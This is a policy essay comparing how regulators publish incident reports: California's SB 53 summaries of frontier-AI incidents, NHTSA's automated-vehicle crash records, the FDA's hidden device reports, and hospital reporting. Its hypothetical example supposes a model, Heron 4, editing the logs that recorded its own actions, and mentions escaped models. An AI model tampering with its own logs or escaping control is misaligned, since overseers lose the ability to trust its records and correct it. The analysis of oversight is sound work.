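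CIRCIA goes further and requires CISA to report on its search for missing reports. Under another part of govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the director of CISA can ask a company for information if news coverage or other evidence suggests that it failed to report an incident. If the company doesn't give an adequate answer within 72 hours, the director can issue a subpoena. CISA must publish the number of requests and subpoenas each year, with any information about victims anonymized. It also tells Congress how often the director asked the Attorney General to sue, but may leave that figure out of the public version.

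Cal OES has no express power to demand information about incidents that nobody reported to it, but it could publish how often it asked developers about them. If the number was zero in a year with many news reports of escaped models, legislators could ask why. Publishing the number would also give Cal OES a reason to read the news and follow up.

An honest report discloses problems with its data. The European Supervisory Authorities disclose that about 93% of submissions passed their basic checks. They also explain that one company applied the reporting criteria differently for a long period, which inflated the count for its sector. Without this note, readers might have thought the whole sector was unreliable. But the sector is specialized and includes trade repositories and data reporting services, so people who work in it may be able to guess which company was responsible.

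### Two reports on the same year

The previous section imagined a year in which six frontier developers had four incidents. Larkmoor had two of them, one of which injured somebody, and two other companies had one each. A bare report on that year might read:

> In 2026, the office reviewed four critical safety incidents involving frontier models. The developers reported the incidents and described what happened. This report omits information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The office will continue to work with developers, other agencies and the public to support the safe development of artificial intelligence in California.

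This probably satisfies SB 53, but the only new fact in it is the number four. A more informative report on the same year could be almost as short. An asterisk marks each added item that costs no anonymity:

> In 2026, the office reviewed four critical safety incidents involving frontier models. At least one of them injured someone. Developers discovered all four within 30 days and reported them within 15 days of discovery.
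>
> The office received 11 reports from developers and the public and reviewed all of them within 20 days.* It sent copies of all 11 to the Attorney General.*
>
> The office asked the six frontier developers it knows of for a year-end statement on incidents, and all six answered.* According to their websites, they released 14 new frontier models during the year.*
>
> In some incidents, models could edit the logs that recorded their own actions. Developers should keep such logs where models cannot change them.
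>
> The office does not count a model's attack on another organization unless it injured someone, caused catastrophic harm or involved deception of the developer.* It withholds figures by type and by internal use in any year with fewer than six incidents.* It withheld no other findings on grounds of trade secrets or security.*

Most of the marked items describe the office's own work. The number of new models comes from public websites, and the rule about attacks would be the same no matter who had the incidents. Publishing that rule might also keep readers who remember the Hugging Face attack from wondering whether it was one of the four incidents.

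Some of these items are safe to publish only because of how the office wrote them. It combined reports from developers with reports from the public, so nobody can subtract four from 11 and conclude that a developer had filed seven borderline reports. It sent every report to the Attorney General; if it had sent only one, readers might have connected that report with a later lawsuit. The six-incident minimum is the smallest number that could fill two categories with three companies each. It is also fixed in advance, so when the office withholds the figures in a year with four incidents, readers can't infer how those four were divided.

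The three unmarked additions carry some risk. Someone who already knows that a company reported an incident would learn from the sentence on timing that it met the deadline, which is unlikely to do much harm. The advice about logs reveals one way a model deceived its developer. Deception occurred at three companies in this example, so the advice doesn't identify any one of them, and it could help the others avoid the same failure.

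The most difficult choice is whether to include the sentence on injury. Only Larkmoor had such an incident, and the sentence could send journalists to search court records and ask all six companies about it. A strict three-company minimum would exclude the sentence, but legislators would then read about four incidents without learning that a frontier model had injured someone that year. The words "at least one" hide the number of injuries and give no clue to the company beyond the injury itself, so the sentence seems worth the risk.

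## Federal crash data on automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, publishes a record of each automated vehicle crash that names the company but lets the company withhold its account of what happened. California, by contrast, withholds the company's name.

NHTSA collects these reports under its Standing General Order, which it issued in 2021 and has amended three times, most recently in 2025.

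### Who reports, and when

The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within set conditions, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but the driver must pay attention the whole time. Tesla files reports on both because it sells Level 2 systems called Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) to car owners and has run robotaxis in Austin, Texas, since June 2025.

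Only manufacturers, developers and operators that NHTSA names in the order have to report. There were 106 of them in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order. They must report a crash on a public road if the system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash and the crash meets one of these criteria:

| | ADS | Level 2 |
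|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an inflated air bag, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Within five days | No report for this alone |
| Other property damage | By the 15th of the next month, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle hit something | No report |
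| Crash reports NHTSA expects each year | 5,425 | 3,704 |

The deadlines run from the day the company has "notice" of the crash. Notice includes unverified information from any source, such as a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. If the company later learns new information for certain fields in the report, it must file an update.

These criteria leave companies less room for judgment than SB 53 does. NHTSA made its definition of a crash broad and objective so that companies wouldn't have to judge subjectively what qualifies. A company can check whether an air bag inflated, whereas Larkmoor had to decide whether a gap in a log demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

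NHTSA posts the reports on its website as spreadsheets and updates them monthly. According to the agency's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, each entry includes the company's name, the vehicle's make and model, the month of the crash, the road conditions and what the vehicle hit. To protect individuals, NHTSA removes the day of the month and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number. It adds a code that shows when two reports describe the same crash.

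NHTSA uses the reports to look for defects. In October 2024, for example, the reports led it to open an investigation into FSD crashes in poor visibility. The investigation covered an estimated 2.4 million Teslas, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

### The three fields a company can withhold

A company can ask NHTSA to treat three of the published fields as confidential business information:

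- the version of the automated system
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, which means the conditions the system is designed for, such as certain roads or weather
- the narrative, a written account of the crash

The company marks the text it wants to withhold and files a request with NHTSA's chief counsel. NHTSA keeps the text confidential until the chief counsel decides, so it redacts the text before anyone has checked whether the request is justified.

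Companies can make similar requests for material they later send NHTSA. In a letter dated 9 March, *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked the chief counsel to keep marked information about eight crashes it had reported confidential. It relied on Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

NHTSA tells companies in advance that it will publish the other crash details on the form, reasoning that the public can already get this kind of information from the police and other crash databases.

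### One record, with and without its narrative

Tesla's report 11459 describes a robotaxi crash in Austin in July 2025. At first, the public version replaced the narrative with a notice that the text might contain confidential business information. Tesla released the narrative in May 2026. The table below draws on Alvarez's *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (2026) and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

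| Question | Redacted record | Record with the narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Whose vehicle was it? | Tesla's, a 2026 Model Y | Same |
| What did it hit? | A fixed object, at 8 mph | A metal fence, after going up a curb |
| Was anyone hurt? | One minor injury, with no hospital treatment | Same, and there were no passengers |
| Was the ADS in use? | Yes | Yes, but a remote operator took over before the crash |
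| Why did the car leave the road? | No answer | It wasn't moving forward, so the safety monitor in the car asked for help, and the remote operator drove it into the fence |
| What did Tesla change afterwards? | No answer | No answer |

A remote operator was driving the Tesla when it crashed, but a reader of the redacted record could easily have concluded that Tesla's software had driven into something and hurt somebody. The crash presumably counted as an automated driving system (ADS) crash because the system had been in use during the previous 30 seconds. To prevent another one, an engineer would look at how Tesla trains its remote operators and what they can see, rather than at how well the software detects fences.

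A remote operator crashed another Tesla in January 2026, driving it into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that a safety monitor was behind the wheel in both cases. With both narratives redacted, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could have connected the two crashes from the public data.

The other narratives mostly made Tesla look better. According to Alvarez's labels, another road user hit the Tesla in eight of the 17 crashes, and the Tesla was stationary in six of those. In seven others, the automated system was driving when the Tesla made contact with something, including a trailer hitch, an electrical pole and a dog that ran into the road. The remaining two were the crashes with remote operators.

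A released narrative is the company's own version of events, which NHTSA publishes as submitted. The agency compares reports with police records, news stories and complaints, but it rejected suggestions to require independent verification, partly because this would delay reports. The other fields can be wrong too. Alvarez notes that Tesla corrected report 11459 to show that no air bag had inflated and the car had not been towed.

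### Who redacts

Tesla had redacted all 17 of its ADS narratives before the May 2026 release, but none was redacted afterward. Electrek reported that Tesla had been the only ADS operator to redact its narratives completely, and found detailed accounts from Waymo, Zoox, Avride, May Mobility and the others.

Tesla seems to have continued publishing at least some of its robotaxi narratives. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* includes the narrative of a crash in Dallas in September 2026. The basic fields sound alarming because they list a collision with a fixed object and an injury that required hospital care. According to the narrative, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one of the two riders reported seeking medical care.

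These figures cover only ADS reports, not Tesla's driver-assistance reports. In September, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) still described fatal crashes as hidden.

### The dispute over confidentiality

The Washington Post sued NHTSA under FOIA in May 2024 for more data on crashes that involved Autopilot or FSD. The Drive, a car news site, reported that Tesla opposed the release because competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, which could harm it financially.

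This argument is strongest for version numbers. A rival that knew which software version was running in each of thousands of crashes could try to work out which updates had made Tesla's system safer, and could judge how far ahead or behind Tesla was. The argument is much weaker for the narrative in report 11459, from which a rival would learn very little about Tesla's software. Tesla's robotaxi competitors also routinely publish their narratives, so it is hard to see why publishing them would be so damaging to Tesla.

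According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), a federal judge nevertheless ruled against the Post on two of the three fields. The judge found that the version data and crash narratives were confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm. But NHTSA hadn't shown that revealing whether a vehicle was within its intended operating conditions would cause harm, so the dispute over that field remained unresolved.

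A few months earlier, another FOIA plaintiff had lost a challenge to the confidentiality of Tesla records, according to the Department of Justice's case summary, *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025). The plaintiff relied mainly on an NHTSA rule that gives the agency 20 working days, or 30 in unusual circumstances, to decide on a confidentiality claim after someone requests the information.

Tesla released its robotaxi narratives about a month after the Post ruling. The Post had asked about driver-assistance crashes, so Tesla could defend keeping those narratives secret without contradicting itself. Still, the release makes it harder to believe that a plain description of a crash is usually a valuable secret.

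Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, objected to the redactions in a letter to NHTSA on 4 May. It supported the Standing General Order and accepted that some technical details may be trade secrets. But it thought the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential", because researchers and the public need them to understand how the crash occurred.

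NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, even to state governments. It said it had already limited what companies could claim as confidential and would keep reviewing the redactions.

This answer is fair for text that companies have already submitted, but NHTSA designs the form and could split the narrative into two fields. One would cover what happened on the road and the other how the software behaved, and NHTSA could accept confidentiality claims only for the second. Tesla would then have had to disclose that a remote operator drove into a fence, but could have asked to withhold why its software had stopped. A company might still object that the first field revealed something valuable, but it would have to explain what that information was.

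### The 2025 amendment and the 2026 renewal

The latest amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and reduced what companies have to report. Roach (2026), in *Supporting Statements Part A*, which sets out NHTSA's case for renewing the order, describes the main changes:

- Companies have five days to report the most serious crashes. They previously had one day for deaths, hospital treatment and crashes involving vulnerable road users.
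- Companies no longer have to report every ADS crash, because some minor ones fall below the new property-damage threshold.
- Companies no longer file nil reports in months without a reportable crash or new information.
- When several companies are responsible for the same vehicle, only one has to report, unless another has materially different information.

NHTSA found that it often didn't follow up on the one-day reports for several days anyway, and that most companies contacted it directly after a particularly serious crash. It also found that duplicate reports were of little use and sometimes caused confusion.

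NHTSA now expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down 39% from 31,319. The fall is partly due to the amendment, but NHTSA also has better data for its estimates and expects companies to work faster now that they have experience with the form.

The $1,000 threshold doesn't exempt crashes in which the automated vehicle hits something. If a robotaxi rolls into a parked car and causes $300 of damage, its operator must report the crash. If another car rolls into a stationary robotaxi and causes the same damage, the operator doesn't have to report it, provided that nobody went to hospital and none of the other serious criteria apply. NHTSA intended to filter out many crashes of this second kind because they rarely help it find defects.

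The change makes it harder to compare years, because a company's count no longer includes many minor bumps by other drivers. NHTSA keeps the older reports in a separate archive, so readers at least have some warning that the rules changed. In 2026, the agency declined to change the 30-second rule, partly because a different limit could make trends harder to compare.

Without nil reports, NHTSA has to rely more on complaints, news stories and police reports to find unreported crashes. Cal OES has the same difficulty finding unreported AI incidents, but fewer outsiders are likely to witness them.

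NHTSA also had to renew its approval from the Office of Management and Budget to collect the reports. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to get this approval for this kind of data collection, and people don't have to respond to a request without a valid approval number. The previous three-year approval dated from March 2023. In May 2026, NHTSA sought another three years with the reporting rules unchanged. It is also planning a regulation that would make the order permanent.

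The agency had received 14 comments on the renewal, and most supported it. Commenters also asked for data on miles driven and near misses, among other additions, but NHTSA declined because of the extra work for companies. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for manufacturers, proposed giving companies five business days to report serious crashes instead of five calendar days, and NHTSA rejected that too.

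### Why crash counts don't rank companies

Loynds wrote in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (November 2026) that Tesla's new driverless car had been in eight crashes within two months of its launch. NHTSA's data can't show whether that is a high crash rate, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive.

NHTSA rejected the request for mileage partly because it doesn't intend the order to support comparisons between companies. The order is meant to give early warning of defects, and the agency can ask for mileage when it investigates. That may be enough for NHTSA, but the public gets company names and crash totals without mileage, and readers seem likely to rank companies by those totals.

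Outsiders have tried to estimate the missing mileage. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by Tesla's first 14 robotaxi crashes and got one crash every 57,000 miles. It compared this with Tesla's own benchmark of one minor collision every 229,000 miles and concluded that the robotaxis crashed about four times as often as human drivers.

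All 14 narratives were secret at the time, so CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*, from the same month, reported injuries and whether a robotaxi had collided with a vehicle or a fixed object, but not who had hit whom. The narratives now show that another road user hit the Tesla in six of the 14 crashes. Without those six, the estimate becomes one crash every 100,000 miles.

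Neither figure allows a fair comparison with human drivers. People also get rear-ended, so a benchmark that includes those collisions should be compared with all 14 crashes. But Tesla had to report a tire touching a curb at 2 mph, which most drivers would not report. A fair comparison would count the same kinds of crash for both and use a reliable mileage figure.

Even with mileage data, crash counts are hard to compare because companies differ in how many of their crashes they discover. An ADS operator usually runs its own fleet and gets detailed data from each vehicle. Most cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners, and some can't send crash data to the manufacturer. NHTSA explains that a manufacturer with good data connections may report more crashes simply because it finds out about more. Tesla has reported thousands more driver-assistance crashes than other companies, according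 to Electrek's *Tesla is trying to hide 3 Robotaxi accidents*, but this gap alone doesn't prove that its systems are more dangerous.

According to Consumer Reports, Ford had data connections for monitoring its BlueCruise system but hadn't designed them to send crash data. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from social media two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require manufacturers that are technically able to monitor their vehicles to look for crashes and report them, but NHTSA kept its definition of notice.

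Companies with good data connections to their vehicles can still report crashes late. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Comparisons between companies made before those reports arrived would have undercounted Tesla's crashes.

Comparing an ADS with a Level 2 system is even less reliable, because a robotaxi crash as minor as scraping a pole counts toward its operator's total, while the same crash in a private car using driver assistance isn't counted. Some companies have also put crashes in the wrong category, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct this.

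A company's own mileage figures can help, but readers have to trust the company. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's analysis, used Tesla's safety reports alongside the federal data. In the first nine months of 2026, there were 414 city crashes in which an air bag inflated while a Tesla driver-assistance system was on, up 186% in a year. Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than miles driven. If so, heavier use doesn't explain the whole increase, though Tesla's customers were also doing more of their driving in cities, where driving is more complex. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) complained to NHTSA in June of "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety data, so an analysis that depends on Tesla's figures may have some of the same problems.

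Before NHTSA released any data, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the manufacturers' trade group, supported transparency but warned that the number of incidents would not be enough to judge how safe the systems were. The group had an interest in saying this, but it was right. The crash narratives are part of the context it asked for, so it is awkward for a manufacturer to withhold them and also complain that the counts are misleading.

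### Redaction compared with aggregation

If California published AI incidents the way NHTSA publishes crashes, Larkmoor's logging incident might appear like this:

> Company: Larkmoor AI. Month: May 2026. Type: deception of the developer. Internal use: yes. Injuries: none. Model version: redacted. Within intended operating conditions: redacted. Narrative: redacted.

Federal crash data names the company but can omit the description of what happened. From a report in that form, a reader would know which company to ask, but not that Heron 4 had edited its own logs. California's summary omits company names and need not describe what happened. A reader might learn from it that models at several companies had edited their logs, if Cal OES chose to include this, but not that Larkmoor was one of them.

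| | Federal crash data | California's summary |
|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A record of each crash | Combined information on a year's incidents |
| Company name | Always public | Never public |
| Account of what happened | Public unless the company claims confidentiality | Only what Cal OES chooses to include, in combined form |
| Who decides what to withhold | The company at first, then NHTSA's chief counsel | Cal OES |
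| Can readers see that something is missing? | Yes | Only if Cal OES tells them |
| How often | Monthly | Yearly |

Tesla's crashes show what redacted company reports and anonymized summaries can each leave out. If NHTSA had published only an anonymized summary covering all ADS operators, it could have included a sentence explaining that remote operators had been driving in two of the crashes. Every company would then have learned of a hazard that Tesla's redactions kept out of the public data for up to 10 months. But nobody could have held Tesla responsible, and a customer in Austin wouldn't have known which robotaxi service had the problem.

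Because each redaction in the crash data carried Tesla's name, journalists could show that its robotaxi competitors had published what Tesla withheld, and they repeatedly criticized Tesla. It isn't clear whether this is why Tesla changed its mind. Readers of an anonymized summary, by contrast, couldn't tell a company that gave Cal OES a vague two-line description from one that sent ten careful pages.

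Redactions are also easier to reverse than aggregation. When Tesla released its narratives, readers could match each one to a report they already had, so they could go back to the July 2025 crash and correct their first impression of it. Readers of California's totals would have no individual reports to go back to. If Larkmoor published its own account of the logging incident in 2028, readers couldn't be sure which incident in the 2026 total it described, or whether Cal OES had counted it.

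NHTSA's reason for publishing company names applies less well to AI. A crash on a public road usually has witnesses and often a police report, so the company's involvement is rarely secret. An incident on a developer's own servers may have no outside witnesses, and in that case publishing the developer's name would reveal its involvement for the first time. The reason does apply to AI incidents that are already public, such as the Hugging Face attack.

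NHTSA could also combine the two methods. It has every narrative in full, including the redacted ones, so it could publish yearly totals of causes across all companies alongside the individual records. A total for "remote operator driving" would have revealed the pattern without quoting Tesla's text. With only Tesla redacting everything, NHTSA would need to combine Tesla's crashes with the other operators' so that readers couldn't work out Tesla's share by subtraction. Under SB 53, Cal OES can publish similar totals, but not the named records that would let readers check them.

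## What outsiders lose and whether secrecy improves reporting

A business that lets Larkmoor's models work on its servers wants to know about Larkmoor, but California's summary covers only the industry as a whole. A total without names leaves at least five of the business's likely questions unanswered. Cal OES could answer some of them without identifying anyone.

| Question | Could Cal OES answer it without naming a company? |
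|---|---|
| Which company had the incident? | No |
| Has it happened there before? | Partly, by counting repeat incidents |
| Were the company's public claims true? | Partly, by counting incidents that contradicted a published claim |
| Did the agency act well? | Mostly, if someone independent reads the filings |
| Did risk rise, or only reporting? | Partly, with figures on severity and use |

### Questions that need more than a total

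The company's name matters most to people who can act on it. After one death and four serious injuries, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned hospitals about one type of staple cartridge for surgical staplers. According to Health Exec's *FDA issues emergency alert on surgical stapler reloads after 1 death*, the alert gave the product's name and part numbers so that hospitals could find and quarantine the cartridges. A hospital that knew only that some company's cartridge had failed would have had to stop using every company's cartridges or carry on as before. Larkmoor's customers would face the same choice after reading an anonymous account of the logging incident.

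Repeat incidents are easier to report. Cal OES could count them, and it could also give each developer a permanent code letter, so that readers would see one incident at company Q in 2026 and two more in 2027. The requirement for aggregated information may rule out code letters. They are also risky, because if a journalist worked out Q's identity from any one incident, readers would know who was responsible for all three.

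To check a company's claims, someone has to compare the incident with what the company published. Suppose Larkmoor's framework says that staff check every model's logs daily. Heron 4's gap lasted two days, so Cal OES could write that one developer hadn't followed its own framework. Readers would learn that these frameworks aren't always reliable, but they wouldn't know which company's framework to distrust.

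Employees can provide a partial check. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California law protects any employee who tells the government that a large developer has made materially false statements about catastrophic risk or concealed an incident. The law doesn't protect contractors, whom AI companies often hire for safety testing, and the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating. Even when a report succeeds, only officials learn that the claim was false, and the public may go on believing it.

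Outsiders can judge Cal OES partly by how many reports it reviewed and how quickly. Cal OES can publish those figures, but it would be choosing the figures used to judge it. Outsiders also need to know whether it made sensible decisions, for example when it rejected a borderline report. A state auditor could read a sample of the filings and publish an assessment without naming companies.

Pennsylvania's hospital figures suggest a way to tell whether a rise in reports reflects more risk or better reporting. Hospitals there must report events that harmed patients or could have. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Pennsylvania’s patient safety database tops 300,000 reports, a first in 2024* gives a 9.5% increase in reports for 2024, but only a 1.1% increase in events that caused a high degree of harm. Severe injuries are harder to overlook, so much of the increase probably came from hospitals reporting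 more of the minor events. Cal OES could make the same comparison, but it would learn very little if it had three incidents one year and four the next.

### The FDA's hidden reports on medical devices

The FDA's experience shows what can happen when an agency holds reports that the people who need them don't know about. Manufacturers must tell the FDA when a medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. The agency publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE, which doctors and researchers search for signs of safety problems.

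From 1997, device manufacturers could ask for an exemption called alternative summary reporting. Exempted manufacturers sent the FDA periodic spreadsheets, which the public didn't see, instead of filing a separate report on each well-known problem. Shuren, then the director of the FDA's device center, put the number of exemptions at 108 in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. He defended the program as a way to review familiar problems efficiently and concentrate on new ones.

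The FDA did need something like this. Larry Kessler, a former official who helped design the program, recalled that about 15 staff members were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. Spreadsheets let reviewers look for new problems or sudden increases. But the agency could also have published the spreadsheets. Kessler said the list of exempted devices was public when the program began, and he was surprised to learn that it no longer was.

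His account comes from KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, a March 2019 investigation that brought the program to wide attention. It found that manufacturers had sent at least 1.1 million reports through the program since 2016, covering about 100 types of device. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said he had never heard of the program.

Surgical staplers were the most striking example. Surgeons use them to cut and seal tissue inside the body, and a patient can bleed to death if a stapler fails on a large blood vessel. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports.

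Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, saw a stapler lock up during an appendix operation. He searched MAUDE for similar failures and found none. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had either experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. The FDA already had thousands of reports that would have answered his question.

The comparison between 84 and 10,000 somewhat exaggerates how much was missing. MAUDE had separate entries for staplers and for the staples themselves, though experts consider these different names for the same problem. KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* reported a later FDA count that combined them, with nearly 110,000 reports from 2011 to 2018. About 56,000 of those had gone to the hidden database, so a surgeon who knew to search under both names would still have missed about half.

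Secrecy also distorted comparisons between manufacturers. Covidien, a leading maker of staplers, used the exemption, while its main competitor, Ethicon, said it did not. Anyone who compared the two in MAUDE therefore saw only part of Covidien's record but supposedly all of Ethicon's. Christine Posin, a former manager at a device company, said that sales representatives at exempted companies could show doctors a printout of only the public reports.

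Trends were just as unreliable. Covidien's parent company, Medtronic, publicly reported 1,000 staple malfunctions or injuries in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after the exemption had ended, though staples hadn't become 11 times more dangerous. The public figures for breast implants were misleading in the other direction. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *FDA kept hundreds of thousands of breast implant incidents hidden from public* reported that the FDA had received more than 350,000 reports since 2009, over 20 times as many as it had posted. "It looked like these devices had become safer, but they hadn't," one patient said in the Associated Press' *Breast Implant Injuries Hidden As Patients’ Questions Mount*.

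Even a public report could hide many injuries. Under another exemption, makers of pelvic mesh could combine injuries alleged in lawsuits into one MAUDE report and send the details to the FDA separately. One such report covered 1,175 injuries, but anyone counting reports would have counted it as one.

### What disclosure changed

The FDA ended the program in stages. A spokeswoman told KFF Health News that the agency revoked most manufacturers' exemptions in 2017. Staplers lost their eligibility in February 2019. When the agency stopped accepting summary reports on breast implants, two senior officials, Abernethy and Shuren, cited the public value of having the reports readily available. In June 2019, the agency revoked the last 13 manufacturers' exemptions and published the data from 1999 onward. KFF Health News counted 5.7 million incidents, while ICIJ's *FDA Releases Vast Trove of Hidden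 Medical Device Injury and Malfunction Reports* reported more than 6 million. KFF counted each report number only once, which may explain the difference. According to ICIJ, the release roughly doubled the number of device reports open to the public.

Outsiders soon found things in the data that the FDA had not told the public. KFF Health News' *Medical Device Failures Brought To Light Now Bolster Lawsuits And Research* describes several results:

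- Pharm3r, a data company, found that 44% of the devices in the hidden data were implants, compared with 10% in MAUDE.
- The ECRI Institute, a nonprofit that advises hospitals on safety, ranked misuse of surgical staplers as the year's top technology hazard and told doctors to have a backup plan.
- An FDA official said her office was looking more closely at dental implants, which accounted for more than 2 million reports.
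- Lorraine Bonner, a retired doctor whose surgical staples had allegedly leaked, decided to sue Covidien after learning of the hidden reports. Covidien denied her claims.

The release also let outsiders check the FDA's own work. Exempted manufacturers were not supposed to include deaths in their summaries, except some involving certain older heart valves. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* identified 176 deaths, of which 59 didn't qualify for the exception. The FDA said its standard practice was to ask manufacturers about such entries, but only eight of the 59 appeared to have been revised. The agency pointed out that ineligible deaths made up just 0.001% of the reports. That can be right too, but the percentage alone wouldn't have shown how few of the entries seemed to have been corrected.

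The FDA also regulated staplers more strictly. They had been in its lowest-risk class, along with tongue depressors. In May 2019 an advisory panel unanimously recommended a higher class, and the FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021) made the change. Manufacturers now need FDA review before selling a new stapler for internal use and must include specific warnings with it.

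It isn't clear how much of this was due to the exposure. The FDA proposed the reclassification less than seven weeks after the March 2019 investigation, so it had probably begun work beforehand. But according to the order, the evidence the FDA relies on to reclassify a device must be publicly available. An agency under a rule like that may struggle to act on reports it keeps confidential. Jack Mitchell of the National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit, asked why the FDA hadn't acted long before, since nobody else had the 56,000 hidden reports.

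Much of the harm came from hiding the totals, which the FDA could have published without naming anyone. If it had announced in 2016 that it was receiving nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions a year, Kwazneski would have had his answer and ECRI could have warned hospitals sooner. Names were needed to compare Covidien with Ethicon and for Bonner to learn what Covidien had reported. The case therefore supports naming companies, but it supports publishing an informative summary more strongly.

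Californians would find it harder to correct a poor summary, because SB 53 exempts developers' filings from public records requests. Journalists could request the FDA's records, though an answer might take two years, and KFF Health News reported that the commissioner eventually pledged to make all the data available.

### The argument for confidentiality

Supporters of confidential reporting think that a regulator learns more if companies don't fear consequences for being honest. The Patient Safety Authority, the independent Pennsylvania agency that collects hospitals' incident reports, says in its *Annual Report* that it can look for solutions only to problems it knows about. Arnold and Llerena want laws to allow anonymized and aggregated reports so that companies aren't punished for looking for and finding problems.

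As an argument for leaving names out of a public report, this depends on three premises:

1. Naming companies deters them from reporting.
2. Reports help people prevent later incidents.
3. This learning is worth more than the accountability that the public loses.

The claim about deterrence is most convincing when reporting is voluntary. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones, so a cautious company has a good reason to stay silent. But if the law requires a report, staying silent is also risky.

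The FDA's history suggests that legal duties can matter more than secrecy. Kessler said thousands of reports a month began to arrive after scandals over underreporting led to criminal penalties for device companies. That was before the secret program existed. When Medtronic's exemption ended, it publicly filed thousands of staple reports under its own name. Carmakers and robotaxi companies also still report crashes to NHTSA under their own names, although some have redacted the narratives.

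These examples show that regulators can get a lot of reports from companies they name publicly. Naming may still affect reporting, because nobody knows how many events the companies left out.

### Hospitals in Minnesota and Pennsylvania

Hospitals might seem a better test, because states differ in what they publish about them. Minnesota requires hospitals and surgical centers to report 29 kinds of serious and often preventable events, such as surgery on the wrong body part, and to investigate the causes. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Adverse Health Events Chartbook* (2026) directs readers to the department's website for each facility's figures. Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority analyzes reports from across the state and publishes statewide totals.

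Minnesota's hospitals have reported more events over time, even though the public can see which hospital reported them:

| Reporting year, ending in October | Events reported in Minnesota |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 316 |
| 2017 | 342 |
| 2018 | 384 |
| 2023 | 610 |
| 2024 | 624 |

The total nearly doubled from 2015 to 2024. The 2015 figure comes from the Minnesota Department of Health's *Adverse Health Events in Minnesota 2016 Public Report* (2016), the next two from Insurance Journal (2019), and the 2024 figure from the Mankato Free Press, which described it as an increase of 14.

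If naming hospitals strongly deterred them from reporting, the number might have stayed low. The increase could mean that more patients were harmed, that hospitals became more willing to report, or both. The state has also changed its reporting period, and the Minnesota Department of Health announced that the next report would cover about 15 months, so a higher total in that report wouldn't necessarily mean a worse year.

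Pennsylvania's hospitals file hundreds of times as many reports as Minnesota's, but this isn't evidence that anonymity works. Pennsylvania has more people, and according to the Patient Safety Authority's *About PSA*, it is the only state that requires facilities to report all harm and all potential harm. If a nurse catches a wrong dose before giving it, the hospital would file a report in Pennsylvania but probably not in Minnesota.

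A fair test would follow the same kinds of event in the same hospitals before and after a state began naming the hospitals. Researchers would also need an independent count of those events, for instance from patients' medical records, to calculate what share the hospitals reported and whether naming reduced it. They can't work this out from either state's published totals.

Minnesota shows that a state can name hospitals and still try to learn from their mistakes. The Minnesota Medical Association's *Adverse Health Events Increase Slightly in Latest MDH Numbers* describes the system's goal as balancing quality improvement with accountability and giving hospitals opportunities to learn from each other. Naming hospitals also lets local people ask questions. The Mankato Free Press reported that the Mayo Clinic's Mankato hospital had 15 adverse events in a year, three of which involved poor care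 and caused serious injury. The newspaper asked the hospital about them but got no response.

### Mandatory reports still depend on judgment

The best reply in defense of confidentiality is that a legal duty to report doesn't settle what has to be reported. Even in Minnesota, which lists 29 reportable events, the facility ultimately decides whether an event qualifies and how to categorize it, as the Minnesota Hospital Association's *May 2025 Recommendations Guidance Document* (2025) explains. The association publishes advice on unclear cases to help hospitals make these decisions more consistently.

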